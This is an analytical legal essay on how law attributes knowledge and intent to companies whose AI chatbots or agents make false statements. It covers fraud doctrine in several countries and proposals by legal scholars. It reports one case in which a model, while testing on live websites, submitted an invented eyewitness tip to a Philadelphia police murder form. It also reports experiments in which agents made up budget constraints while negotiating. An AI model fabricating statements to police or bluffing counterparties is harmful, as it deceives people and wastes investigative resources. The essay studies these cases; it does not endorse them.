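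The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took this worry seriously in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The company, SAIC, had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on whether industry could reuse slightly radioactive material. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but did business with organizations that had a stake in the answer. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for federal money. The trial judge let the jury rely on the collective knowledge of SAIC's employees, and the company faced a judgment of about $6.5 million.

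The D.C. Circuit threw out the False Claims Act verdict because of that instruction and sent the claim back to the trial court. Under the Act, the government did not have to prove intent to defraud. It only had to prove that the company acted "knowingly", which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The court held that pieces of innocent knowledge, held by employees who may never have spoken to one another, do not add up to any of these. In its view, treating the sum as knowledge would punish companies for a loose kind of constructive knowledge that Congress had not adopted.

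The two appeals courts were interpreting different statutes, so their decisions do not strictly conflict. *Bank of New England* concerned the bank's own duty to notice and report certain transactions. A bank could defeat that duty if it were allowed to split the task among its staff and then plead ignorance. SAIC was accused of making false claims, which is closer to what the lender's chatbot did. A court would probably find the D.C. Circuit's reasoning the better guide for a fraud claim against the lender, and the customers' collective knowledge argument would fail.

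This outcome is defensible if liability for fraud expresses blame. Someone who knows both facts can correct the chatbot, while two people who each know only one have no reason to try. The outcome is less satisfying if we blame the lender for how it divided the work. Some scholars do, and look for intent in the organization rather than in its employees.

### What automation changes

Before chatbots, the lender would have needed people to answer the same questions, say 20 clerks who each took 5,000 calls a year and all sometimes gave the false answer. If each clerk had an independent one-in-ten chance of knowing about the fee, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of them knew. One guilty employee is enough to make the company liable under *respondeat superior*, so a prosecutor would have had good odds of finding one before the chatbot replaced all 20 clerks.

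The effect varies with the attribution rule, as the table shows for two versions of the lender's case.

| Rule | A clerk who knows about the fee says repayment is free | The chatbot says it, and no employee knows both facts |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | The clerk's knowledge is the lender's | No employee's knowledge is sufficient |
| Identification doctrine | The clerk is too junior to count | No director knew |
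| Senior manager rule | The clerk is too junior to count | The lender is liable only if a senior manager committed an offence |
| Collective knowledge | No adding up is necessary | The lender knew, if the court accepts the doctrine |

Replacing clerks with chatbots therefore hinders American prosecutors more than English ones, who could rarely attribute a clerk's guilty mind to a large company anyway. The effect is greater in English civil law than in English criminal law, because an employer is vicariously liable for a junior employee's deceit. Petrin notes that agency law currently allows only humans and legal entities to be agents, so a chatbot cannot replace the clerk as the company's agent.

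Petrin expects few cases in which no one can be held liable. Most harm from AI can be traced to a company's failure in areas such as design, testing or supervision, which ordinary liability rules can handle. He identifies two exceptions. In one, everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable. In the other, the law requires specific intent or knowledge that no person or company behind the system had. The lender skipped its audit, so the customers can probably prove negligence, but a prosecutor charging fraud faces the second exception.

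He also thinks that American cases on "collective scienter", some brought by investors, could support a better approach to AI. A court would ask whether the enterprise as a whole had failed to meet an objective standard of care, so it would not need to find a guilty employee. But failing to meet a standard of care is negligence, even for a whole enterprise, and proving it would not satisfy a statute that requires knowledge or intent.

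Automation can also make a company's knowledge easier to prove. Nobody at the lender's head office would have listened to 100,000 telephone calls, but a chatbot's conversations are usually stored as text, and one manager could see both the false answer and the correct fee in a single report. The lender would then have an employee who knew the answer was false. Whether automation widens the gap therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone reads the logs.

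### How prosecutors treat misleading AI

As of early December 2026, no American or British prosecutor appears to have charged a company over a false statement that its AI system wrote. Prosecutors in Paris came closer in November 2025, when they extended an existing investigation of the social network X to posts in which its chatbot, Grok, repeated Holocaust denial.

American cases involving AI and deception have so far concerned lies told by people. In April 2026, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of the former chief executive and former finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold an AI platform for training and education. According to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), the alleged false statements were about the company's finances, and the product's output was not at issue.

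On November 5, 2026, the US Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the Trump administration's official term for AI. According to Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*, Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up to deal with misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. At the task force's request, prosecutors must notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and before they seek charges. On the same day, prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three foreign nationals who allegedly used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and took more than $129 million. Attribution isn't a problem in such a case because the accused allegedly decided to deceive people and used AI to do it.

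Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the task force also takes over a unit created in January to challenge state AI laws in federal court. The officials who coordinate AI prosecutions could therefore end up opposing state laws that would make companies liable for their chatbots.

On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. It is the department's clearest position so far on whose state of mind matters. The guidance starts from the principle that using AI "does not change the elements of an offense" (quoted in Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Unexpected behavior by a system does not by itself create criminal liability, and delegating a task to a system does not protect anyone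 from liability. Ordinary principles apply when responsible staff took part in a crime with the required state of mind, which for some offenses includes willful blindness.

This is *respondeat superior* with no adjustment for AI, so the prosecutor still has to find a guilty person. Blanche also told prosecutors that weak controls do not necessarily prove a guilty state of mind under most statutes. A footnote gives the Bank Secrecy Act as an exception. The reporting duty in *Bank of New England* comes from the same body of law, so the department's exception covers the field where collective knowledge has succeeded most. According to another footnote, prosecutors can also bring civil cases under the False Claims Act, where they would have to address *Science Applications*.

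Controls matter more when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company that may have committed an offence. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that prosecutors will consider how well the company's leaders appear to understand the risks of AI and whether they responded with suitable controls. Prosecutors may give credit for a compliance program that devoted proper resources to managing those risks, even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Instructing an AI system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that a compliance program works.

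Prosecutors should also ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what people told the system to do, what warnings they received and what the system did. The guidance singles out *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the provider of an AI model does not store prompts or outputs. The guidance creates no duty to keep records, but prosecutors may ask whether the choice to use this arrangement was reasonable given the risks. If the lender had kept no record of its chatbot's conversations, investigators might never learn that 2,000 customers had received the same false answer.

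Older cases about dangerous products suggest that juries and prosecutors are cautious even when a crime requires only recklessness. Just Security describes the prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide in Indiana, after three people died in a fire in one of its Pinto cars. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about a defect in the fuel tank and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but a customer-service chatbot usually has no equivalent human operator to charge.

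The developer of the lender's model would be even harder to prosecute. The lender may not have committed fraud at all. If it did, prosecutors would have to show that the developer acted in order to help the fraud succeed, and supplying a general product with some awareness of misuse is usually not enough. Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, then dropped the case four days into the trial. They had more success against executives of Backpage, a classified-ads site whose staff had edited prostitution ads to disguise them. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses looks much more like FedEx than Backpage.

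Federal investigators looking into the lender itself would probably begin with the product manager's messages about the cancelled audit. Unless those messages showed that she suspected the false answer or was avoiding finding out about it, the investigators would have no one to charge, even though the company was badly run.

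## Can a company have an intent that none of its staff has?

Investigators who need a guilty person may find nobody at the lender to charge. They could instead look for a guilty state of mind in the lender itself, but that makes sense only if an organization can believe or intend something that none of its members does. There is a fairly simple argument that it can.

### Three managers and a vote

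The argument is the *discursive dilemma*, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss in *Group Agency* (2011). It arises when a group votes on several connected questions. Suppose three of the lender's managers vote on whether there is a fee for repayment and whether the chatbot says repayment is free. They also vote on whether customers are misled, which follows if both are true.

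| Manager | The chatbot says repayment is free | There is a fee | Customers are misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent. B thinks the lender has dropped the fee, and C thinks the chatbot quotes it correctly. But each premise has majority support, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Counting votes on every question therefore gives the group a contradictory view, so it needs some other procedure. If the managers vote only on the premises and then draw the conclusion, the group's view is that customers are misled, although two of its three members disagree.

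With one more premise, the group can reach a conclusion that *nobody* in it accepts. Suppose the managers also vote on whether customers believe the chatbot. A rejects only this new premise, B rejects only the one about the fee, and C rejects only the one about what the chatbot says. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the group concludes that customers are misled, even though all three managers think that is wrong.

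The argument shows that a group's view depends on its procedures as well as its members. It doesn't prove that the lender believed its customers were misled, because the lender's managers never voted on any of this. Collective knowledge, by contrast, combines what employees know even if the company had no procedure for doing so.

### Corporate culture

Australia's federal criminal law already lets prosecutors look for fault in the organization. Section 12.3 of its Criminal Code applies when an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company has the required state of mind if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can establish this by proving that:

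- the board carried out the conduct with the required state of mind, or authorized or permitted the offence;
- a senior manager did so, unless the company proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent it;
- the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance"; or
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

Culture here means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice, either in the whole company or in the part where the events took place. A call center might have a manual that forbids lying about fees but a bonus scheme that rewards it. Prosecutors could use the scheme as evidence of what the company tolerated, even if no director knew how staff were earning their bonuses.

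The lender tuned the chatbot for satisfaction, cancelled the accuracy audit and apparently gave nobody the job of comparing the chatbot's answers with the loan contracts. A prosecutor could argue that it had failed to maintain a culture of compliance. The lender would reply that neglecting to check a chatbot is very different from tolerating fraud.

The false statement is also hard to attribute to the company. Under section 12.2, a company commits the physical part of an offence through an employee, agent or officer. A chatbot is none of these, so the prosecutor would have to argue that the staff who ran it made the statement. The culture provisions were meant for companies whose employees break the law while the directors look innocent, and they fit less well when no employee has broken it.

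The Code fits the lender's case much better for offences of negligence, but fraud is not one of them. In a negligence case, a court can look at the conduct of all the employees together and treat a failure to get information to the right people as evidence of negligence. That is almost exactly the situation of the engineer and the contracts officer.

Culture is also hard to prove. Written policies nearly always favor obeying the law, so prosecutors have to find witnesses and internal messages that show a different practice. Departments differ, so a bad attitude in the sales team is weak evidence about the people who run the chatbot. Prosecutors have seldom used the provisions. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, notes that several Australian statutes, including part of the main companies legislation, instead require a single officer, employee or agent to have had the required state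 of mind.

### Reading intent from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, argues that a company shows its intentions through the systems it adopts and runs, which give courts something more concrete to examine than culture. She calls this theory *systems intentionality*. Operating a system is deliberate, so the company has at least a general intention to do what the system does. Whether it also intends a particular result depends on the system's features. Under the theory, the company counts as knowing the features that make the system work, and if it says a result was an accident or a mistake, it has to prove it.

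Bant compares the company to a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake, whether they beat the eggs by hand, use a food processor or have a helper who secretly hopes the cake will fail. If the cook makes pancakes instead, they can claim that a step went wrong, but the claim becomes hard to believe if they keep making pancakes and never change the recipe.

Two judges of Australia's highest court used this kind of reasoning in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses costing up to A$20,000. The government paid the fees, and students who were still enrolled two weeks into a unit owed it the money plus 20%. Outside recruiters earned a commission on students who stayed enrolled past that date, which gave them a reason to sign up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the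 course.

The college's staff used two safeguards: they phoned applicants when the recruiter was not with them, and they withdrew students who never logged in and could not be reached. In September 2015, with enrolments falling, the college dropped both. Its monthly income from the loan scheme grew from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. Among students who passed the first deadline, the share who completed no units rose from 81.9% to 98.9%.

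The consumer regulator accused the college of unconscionable conduct, which roughly means business behavior far outside accepted standards. The college argued that it had not intended anyone to be misled or wrongly enrolled. The court dismissed the college's appeal. According to Sprintlaw's *Selected cases*, the Federal Court ordered the college and its parent to pay large penalties in 2025. A senior executive also had to pay one, and the court barred him from managing companies for three years.

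Justice Michelle Gordon, citing Bant, wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems". She inferred the college's intention from its decision to dismantle controls it knew protected students. She wrote that evidence in such cases could include staff scripts, pay criteria, audit results and the default settings of automated programs.

Justice James Edelman reasoned that whoever chooses a means to an end intends the means as well. A person who flies to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go to Manchester, even if they do not want to be there. In the same way, the college wanted profit, and it adopted a system that produced profit by enrolling more unsuitable and misled students. The regulator did not have to show that any individual had chosen this. He compared the company to an Australian rules football team, which can score a point without any of its players scoring when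 an opponent forces the ball through the posts.

The case is weaker authority for AI than these passages suggest. The consumer statute expressly covers a "system of conduct", so the judges had a firm legal basis for looking at the system as a whole. The college's key staff also knew about both risks, and the executive was personally liable because he knew the essential facts. Chief Justice Stephen Gageler and Justice Jayne Jagot reached the same result from the trial judge's findings of fact. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts two more judges as supporters of Gordon's reasoning. Together with Edelman, they would give it a majority of the seven judges. Bant says only that this is arguable.

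### The lender's system

Edelman accepted that a company can act through automated processes if they arise from a system that senior people authorized. Bant thinks this requirement is too narrow, because companies could deny responsibility for bad practices that developed without formal approval. The lender probably meets the requirement anyway, since somebody senior must have approved the chatbot.

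It is much less clear that the lender *intended* the false answers. The college knew what its safeguards prevented, because half its students had been leaving before the first deadline, many of them through the withdrawal process, but the lender had never measured its chatbot's accuracy. It chose to pursue high ratings, but nobody there knew that some of those ratings might depend on a false statement about fees. It is therefore a stretch to say that the lender chose the false statement as a means of getting high ratings.

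Even foresight might not be enough to establish intent. Edelman treated the belief that a result is inevitable as evidence that someone chose it, not as intention itself. If the product manager had learned about the 2% error rate and done nothing, the lender's lawyer could still argue that the errors were an unwanted side effect. That argument would be weak if the lender had tested a corrected version, seen ratings fall and gone back to the old one.

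Bant's approach is harder on the lender, which would have to prove that the false answers were a mistake. She argues that a system with many coordinated steps rarely works by luck. This argument is persuasive for a recipe or a call-center script, because a person wrote each step. If the lender had given 20 clerks a script that said "repayment is free", a court could reasonably infer that the lender meant them to say it.

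Nobody wrote the steps a language model follows to produce an answer, so it can give the same false answer 2,000 times without anyone having planned it. The repetition is therefore weaker evidence of intent than it would be with a script. Bant replies that an automated system's settings and design still reveal the company's choices. The lender chose to tune the chatbot for satisfaction, launch it and skip the audit. Those choices show that it cared about ratings and did little to ensure accuracy, which looks more like negligence, or perhaps recklessness, than an intention to deceive.

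A court would learn more from what the lender does after discovering the error. If the lender corrected it within days and refunded the fees, it would have a good case that it had made a mistake. If it left the chatbot running for another year, misleading about 38 customers a week, Bant's inference would be hard to reject, because by then someone would have chosen to keep a system with a known effect.

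Who has to prove the mistake also matters. In a civil claim, it seems fair to ask the lender for an explanation, since it has the logs and the tuning records. But in a criminal trial, asking the lender to disprove intent conflicts with the prosecution's burden of proof.

### What later courts have done

Soon after the High Court's decision, Pursuit's *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* predicted that the ruling would affect almost every kind of corporate wrongdoing, including wrongdoing through AI. Later decisions have been more conventional.

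In *Reiche v Neometals* (2026), an employee claimed that his company had made him redundant and then dismissed him because he was a whistleblower. Lyras and Bartlett (2026) report in *Full Federal Court confirms threshold for whistleblower victimisation claims* that the court examined the minds of the individuals who had made the decision. Each director had to give evidence about their reasons for approving the restructure, as did two people who had recommended it. What other senior officers knew did not count if they had played no part in the decision. By June 2026 the employee had asked the High Court for permission to appeal.

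In another case that year, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies, was defending a claim by the businessman Clive Palmer that it had investigated him for improper purposes. According to Sprintlaw's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Palmer*, the Commission argued that a corporate body can have a state of mind only through identifiable people and that Palmer had not properly identified them. The judge refused the Commission permission to appeal because Palmer's claim, read as a whole, did name two people.

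Neither case involved an automated system, and a board's decision to cut one job is a poor test of a theory about systems. But both show that Australian judges still rely on an individual's intent when they can identify one. Petrin thinks AI may eventually push the law towards judging the company as a whole, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role.

English law may be moving the same way. Cheong argues that English courts already reason about systems when they decide whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary's operations. But those are negligence cases, so they would only help the lender's customers with a negligence claim, which they can probably win already.

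### Can software be part of a company's mind?

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, offers a more literal account of the corporate mind in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He starts from the *extended mind thesis*, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In their example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, as someone with a good memory would, because he always carries the notebook, can use it easily and trusts what it contains.

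Companies store much of their information on servers and leave many decisions to software. Diamantis proposes that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems. Otherwise, he argues, companies could escape liability by moving work from employees to algorithms. He would treat some of the software as part of the company's mind. Bant borrows his examples of recipes, maps and notes as aids to thought, but she infers the company's intention from its decision to use a system.

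On his approach, the lender might have known everything it needed to know, because its servers held both the loan contracts and the chatbot's conversations. What the engineer and the contracts officer knew would no longer matter. This goes further than collective knowledge, because no human has to know either fact.

However, Otto's notebook suggests a limit. It counts as part of his mind because he consults and trusts it. The lender's staff presumably use the contract files in the same way, but nobody was reading the conversation logs. If unread logs counted as knowledge, a company would "know" every error in every file it has ever stored.

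Treating the chatbot as part of the lender's mind could help the lender. The chatbot told customers that repayment is free. If that answer counts as the lender's own belief, the lender was sincerely mistaken, which is not fraud. The customers could reply that the chatbot is more like the lender's voice than its memory, since no employee asks it about fees. But then its answers are not evidence of what the lender believed, and the customers still have to find the guilty state of mind elsewhere.

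They have a similar difficulty with intent. If the lender intends whatever its chatbot intends, the court has to decide whether the chatbot was trying to create a false belief, which is the question the customers were trying to avoid by turning to the company's state of mind.

### Putting a number on knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to make the extended mind measurable. The idea is that a company knows a fact if it can find it quickly and reliably. Each method of finding the fact gets a score between 0 and 1:

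*S* = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*R*)

Here *T* is the expected time the method takes, *R* is a reference time that suits the context, and *e* is the total error rate, which combines the chances of failing to find the right material (*e*<sub>1</sub>), misstating it (*e*<sub>2</sub>) and checking it wrongly (*e*<sub>3</sub>). If these errors are independent, *e* = 1 − (1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *e*<sub>3</sub>). The company's score is that of its best available method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold.

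Perrier tried this on two imaginary companies with the same 62 invented documents and a threshold of 0.7. On one question, a company with modern AI search found the answer in 2.06 seconds without error. The published scores imply a reference time of 10 seconds, so it scored 1/(1 + 0.206), or 0.83, and counted as knowing the fact. The other company's old keyword search also found the right answer but took 5.90 seconds, so that company scored 0.63 and did not count as knowing the fact. It seems odd to say that a company doesn't know something it can find correctly in six seconds.

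The oddity comes from the reference time, which matters just as much in the lender's case. Suppose the cancelled audit would have taken two hours and covered 200 conversations, leaving a 1.8% chance that the sample contained no false answer. If the reviewers also have a 3% chance of misjudging what they find, and no other errors arise, the total error is 4.7%. With a reference time of one eight-hour working day, the lender scores 0.953/1.25, or 0.76, and so counts as having known that its chatbot was misleading people. With a reference time of one hour, it scores 0.32 and does not count as having known.

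Before using the formula, a court would therefore have to decide how quickly a company should be able to find a fact, which is most of what the parties would dispute. The formula could still help compare companies. If other lenders can check their chatbots in minutes, a lender that needs a month should explain why.

Perrier also separates what a company could have known from what it knew. A high score by itself supports only *constructive knowledge*, meaning that the company should have known. The company has actual knowledge only if it used the method and obtained a reliable result. The lender cancelled its audit, so even a score of 0.99 would not show actual knowledge. The D.C. Circuit rejected a loose form of constructive knowledge in *Science Applications*, and a court hearing a fraud claim would probably do the same here.

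The score can also reward bad record-keeping. A company that scatters its records across old systems takes longer to find anything, so it counts as knowing less. Perrier would treat deliberate obstruction as willful blindness and a general failure to invest in adequate systems as negligence. A court would still need evidence of why the company kept its records that way to distinguish the two, and the formula cannot provide that evidence.

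### Failure to prevent fraud

The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud does not depend on what the company knew or intended. The offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, came into force on 1 September 2025. A large organization is guilty if a person associated with it commits a listed fraud offence, intending to benefit the organization or the clients that person serves on its behalf. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

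The company has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. If convicted, it faces an unlimited fine.

Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organization or on its behalf. The offence requires a *person*, which in English legislation ordinarily means a human being or a body such as a company, so the lender's chatbot would not ordinarily count, even though in everyday language it performs services for the lender. If a court stretched the word to cover software, it would still have to decide whether the chatbot had committed the fraud, and therefore whether a chatbot can be dishonest.

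The developer is a legal person, but it is probably not associated with the lender. Government guidance on the offence distinguishes between acting on an organization's behalf and providing services to it, as outside lawyers and engineers do. A company that licenses a model to the lender looks like such a supplier. A contractor that ran the lender's whole customer-service department would be more likely to count as an associated person, but someone there would still have to commit fraud.

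That leaves the lender's own staff. The product manager counts as an associated person however junior she is, so this offence is easier to apply to her than the senior manager rule. If she suspected that the chatbot was misinforming borrowers and kept it running for the lender's benefit, she may have committed fraud, though the same doubts remain about whether she was dishonest and whether she made the representation. The lender would then have to defend its procedures, and the cancelled audit would be hard to explain. If she thought the complaints were ordinary grumbling, she committed no fraud, so the lender is not guilty of failing to prevent one.

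## Can the law treat an AI system as if it knew and intended?

When every rule of attribution requires a guilty person, one option is to substitute something else for the guilty mind. Courts have long used *legal fictions* for such purposes. These are statements that judges treat as true, whether or not they are, because doing so leads to sensible results. Several scholars and the drafters of a Delaware bill propose something similar for AI. Some would treat the system as if it had known or intended something. Others would replace the missing state of mind with facts about the system's design or the intentions of the people who built it.

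The lender's chatbot is not a clear test of these proposals, because its false answer may have been the machine equivalent of an honest mistake. An event from July 2026 is a clearer one, since almost any human who wrote the same words would have known they were false.

### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the tip and reports Anthropic's observation that the page did not describe the killer.

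Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or making destructive submissions, but they did not bar it from submitting forms in general. The tip was marked as spam and never reached a detective. Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until the company found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on October 7. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

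Suppose a statute makes it a crime to give the police information one knows is false. The Model Penal Code contains a similar offence for people who pretend to have information about a crime when they know they have none. If an Anthropic employee paid to fill in random forms had invented this tip, the employee would have known it was false, and a prosecutor might have attributed that knowledge to the company through respondeat superior. But a model wrote the tip, and nothing known about the incident suggests that anyone at Anthropic was aware of it when the model sent it.

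### The AI system as a tool

The simplest approach treats an AI system as an instrument, like a pen used to write a lie, and holds the user responsible for what it does. Criminal law applies the same idea when someone uses an unwitting person as the instrument. If a poisoner tricks a courier into delivering poison, only the poisoner is guilty.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, scholarly groups challenged the mass cancellation of federal humanities grants. Government staff had used ChatGPT to pick out grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. In May 2026, a federal court in New York treated ChatGPT as the government's chosen instrument, so the government had to answer for ChatGPT's classifications.

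Two states have written part of the tool view into statute. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. Defendants may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault. In a California court, for example, the lender could still argue that nobody could have foreseen its chatbot's false answer.

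Utah's rule is narrower. Since 2024, a company accused of breaking one of the consumer laws that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement or committed the offending act. The rule does not change what has to be proved for each violation. Utah's main consumer sales statute lists deceptive acts that count as violations only if the supplier commits them knowingly or intentionally, so a company accused of one of those acts could still argue that it did not act knowingly.

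The same problem arises with the Philadelphia tip. The tool view makes the submission Anthropic's own act, which prevents the company from calling the model an independent author, but it does not show that anyone there knew what the submission said. Someone who lies with a pen knows what they are writing, and the poisoner knows what is in the parcel. The government staff in the New York case chose the question for ChatGPT and acted on the answers. At Anthropic, nobody chose this form or read what the model put in it. The bars in California and Utah would not help a prosecutor either, since California's covers civil claims and Utah's covers consumer law.

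### The programmer's knowledge

If the tool has no knowledge of its own, a court could use the knowledge of the person who programmed it. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

B2C2 used an automated program to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. One of B2C2's founders had written the program and given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use when it had too little market data. In April 2017 a technical failure at the exchange left almost no other offers on the market. The exchange's software then automatically bought ether for customers whose borrowing seemed under-secured, and it paid B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

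Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which a court can undo a contract if one side was fundamentally mistaken about it and the other side knew. But two computer programs had made these contracts, and no human at B2C2 knew about them at the time. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, at any time from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known that his fallback price would only attract a buyer who was making a mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit such a buyer. He had done neither, so Quoine lost on this point.

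Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. In his view, any such trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong, so he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He thought that asking what the programmer had in mind about trades the programmer never saw was a poor way to adapt an old doctrine to automated markets.

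The majority's approach depends on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same outputs according to rules that a person had written. Its programmer could predict what it would do if market data ran out. Language models lack this feature. Nobody at the lender could have predicted which customers would be told that repayment was free, because nobody wrote a rule about it. It is also unclear who the programmer would be, since one company trained the model and another tuned it.

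On the majority's approach, the prosecutor in the tip case would have to examine what the test's designers knew. They knew that the model would do unpredictable things on random pages, but apparently not that it would invent a witness. Lord Mance's approach leads to the opposite result, because anyone who saw the tip beside the web page would have realized that the model had no information, since there was no description for anyone to match. That is a good reason to undo a bargain, where the losing side only gives back a windfall, but a much weaker reason to convict someone, because the defendant would be punished for what an imaginary reasonable observer would have seen.

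### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would use reasonable observers much more widely. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they propose that courts instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

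In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must prove that a person accused of making threats had some awareness that others would find the words threatening. Without this requirement of a guilty mind, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what the law allows. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that an AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, so there is no reason to extend the same protection to it.

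They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. In the Philadelphia example, the company might have been guilty of a crime if the imaginary employee had filled in the form, but it is not guilty when a model does the same job in the same way, even though the police receive the same false statement.

One difficulty with the proposal is that the people who would pay are human, as Ayres and Balkin themselves stress. Although a program cannot be deterred from speaking, the company that runs it might withdraw a useful service rather than risk being held to have "intended" every foreseeable error. Ayres and Balkin consider a related objection, that listeners have a right to receive what an AI system writes, and answer that listeners' interests do not protect a human who knowingly defames a public figure either. That answer works for deliberate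 lies but is less convincing for honest errors, which the law on public figures protects so that people will keep speaking.

The presumption of intent also goes further than the authority they cite for it. The Restatement of Torts treats people as intending a result if they know it is certain or substantially certain to follow. A foreseeable result can be quite unlikely. A false answer is foreseeable in any one of the lender's conversations, but a 2% chance is far below substantial certainty.

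For the hypothetical crime in Philadelphia, the reasonableness rule would replace "knowingly false" with "unreasonably run", and a jury would ask whether Anthropic should have let a model submit forms on live websites without supervision. That is a sensible question for a civil court, but a conviction would label the company as having knowingly lied to the police when it had only been careless. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is more persuasive in defamation and copyright, the areas through which they mainly develop it, because the usual result there is damages.

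### When conduct looks intentional

Gervais and Nay think courts should decide case by case whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and they offer five factors for doing so: the system's autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque its workings are, and how sensitive the setting is. The factors support different conclusions in the two cases.

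| Factor | The lender's chatbot | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low, since it answers questions that customers choose | High, since the model chose the task and invented the story |
| Persistence | None visible in a single answer | Little, since the model met no obstacle |
| Encouraging reliance | Strong, since the lender invites borrowers to ask | Weak in the design of the test, though the tip reads like a witness's account |
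| Opacity | High until someone compares the model before and after tuning | The logs show what the model did, but not necessarily why |
| Sensitive setting | Yes, consumer finance | Yes, a murder inquiry, though Anthropic had not picked the site |

Gervais and Nay do not weight the factors or set a threshold, so two judges could agree on every row of this table and still reach different verdicts. Opacity is also an odd factor to include, because a system that nobody can explain is no more likely to have intended anything. They argue more convincingly that a company that controls a system it cannot explain should bear the consequences of the missing evidence. That rule is about who has to prove what, and a court could adopt it without mentioning intent.

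They support the first two factors with experiments. In 50 trials, AI agents faced a series of failures while working towards a goal, and none drifted to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints without being told to bluff. The experiments were controlled, and an AI coding tool designed and ran most of them, so they are weak evidence about any commercial product. Even so, a company that reads such results and then uses an agent to negotiate will find it hard to claim that it didn't foresee bluffing.

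That point about companies matters more than the label "intentional". Gervais and Nay oppose attributing a guilty mind to the machine in criminal cases, because punishment makes sense only for someone who can be blamed. They would look instead at the decision to deploy the system. If executives knew it was likely to act unlawfully in a sensitive setting and released it without adequate safeguards, they may have been reckless. Legislatures could also create endangerment offences, which punish people for creating a serious risk whether or not anyone is harmed.

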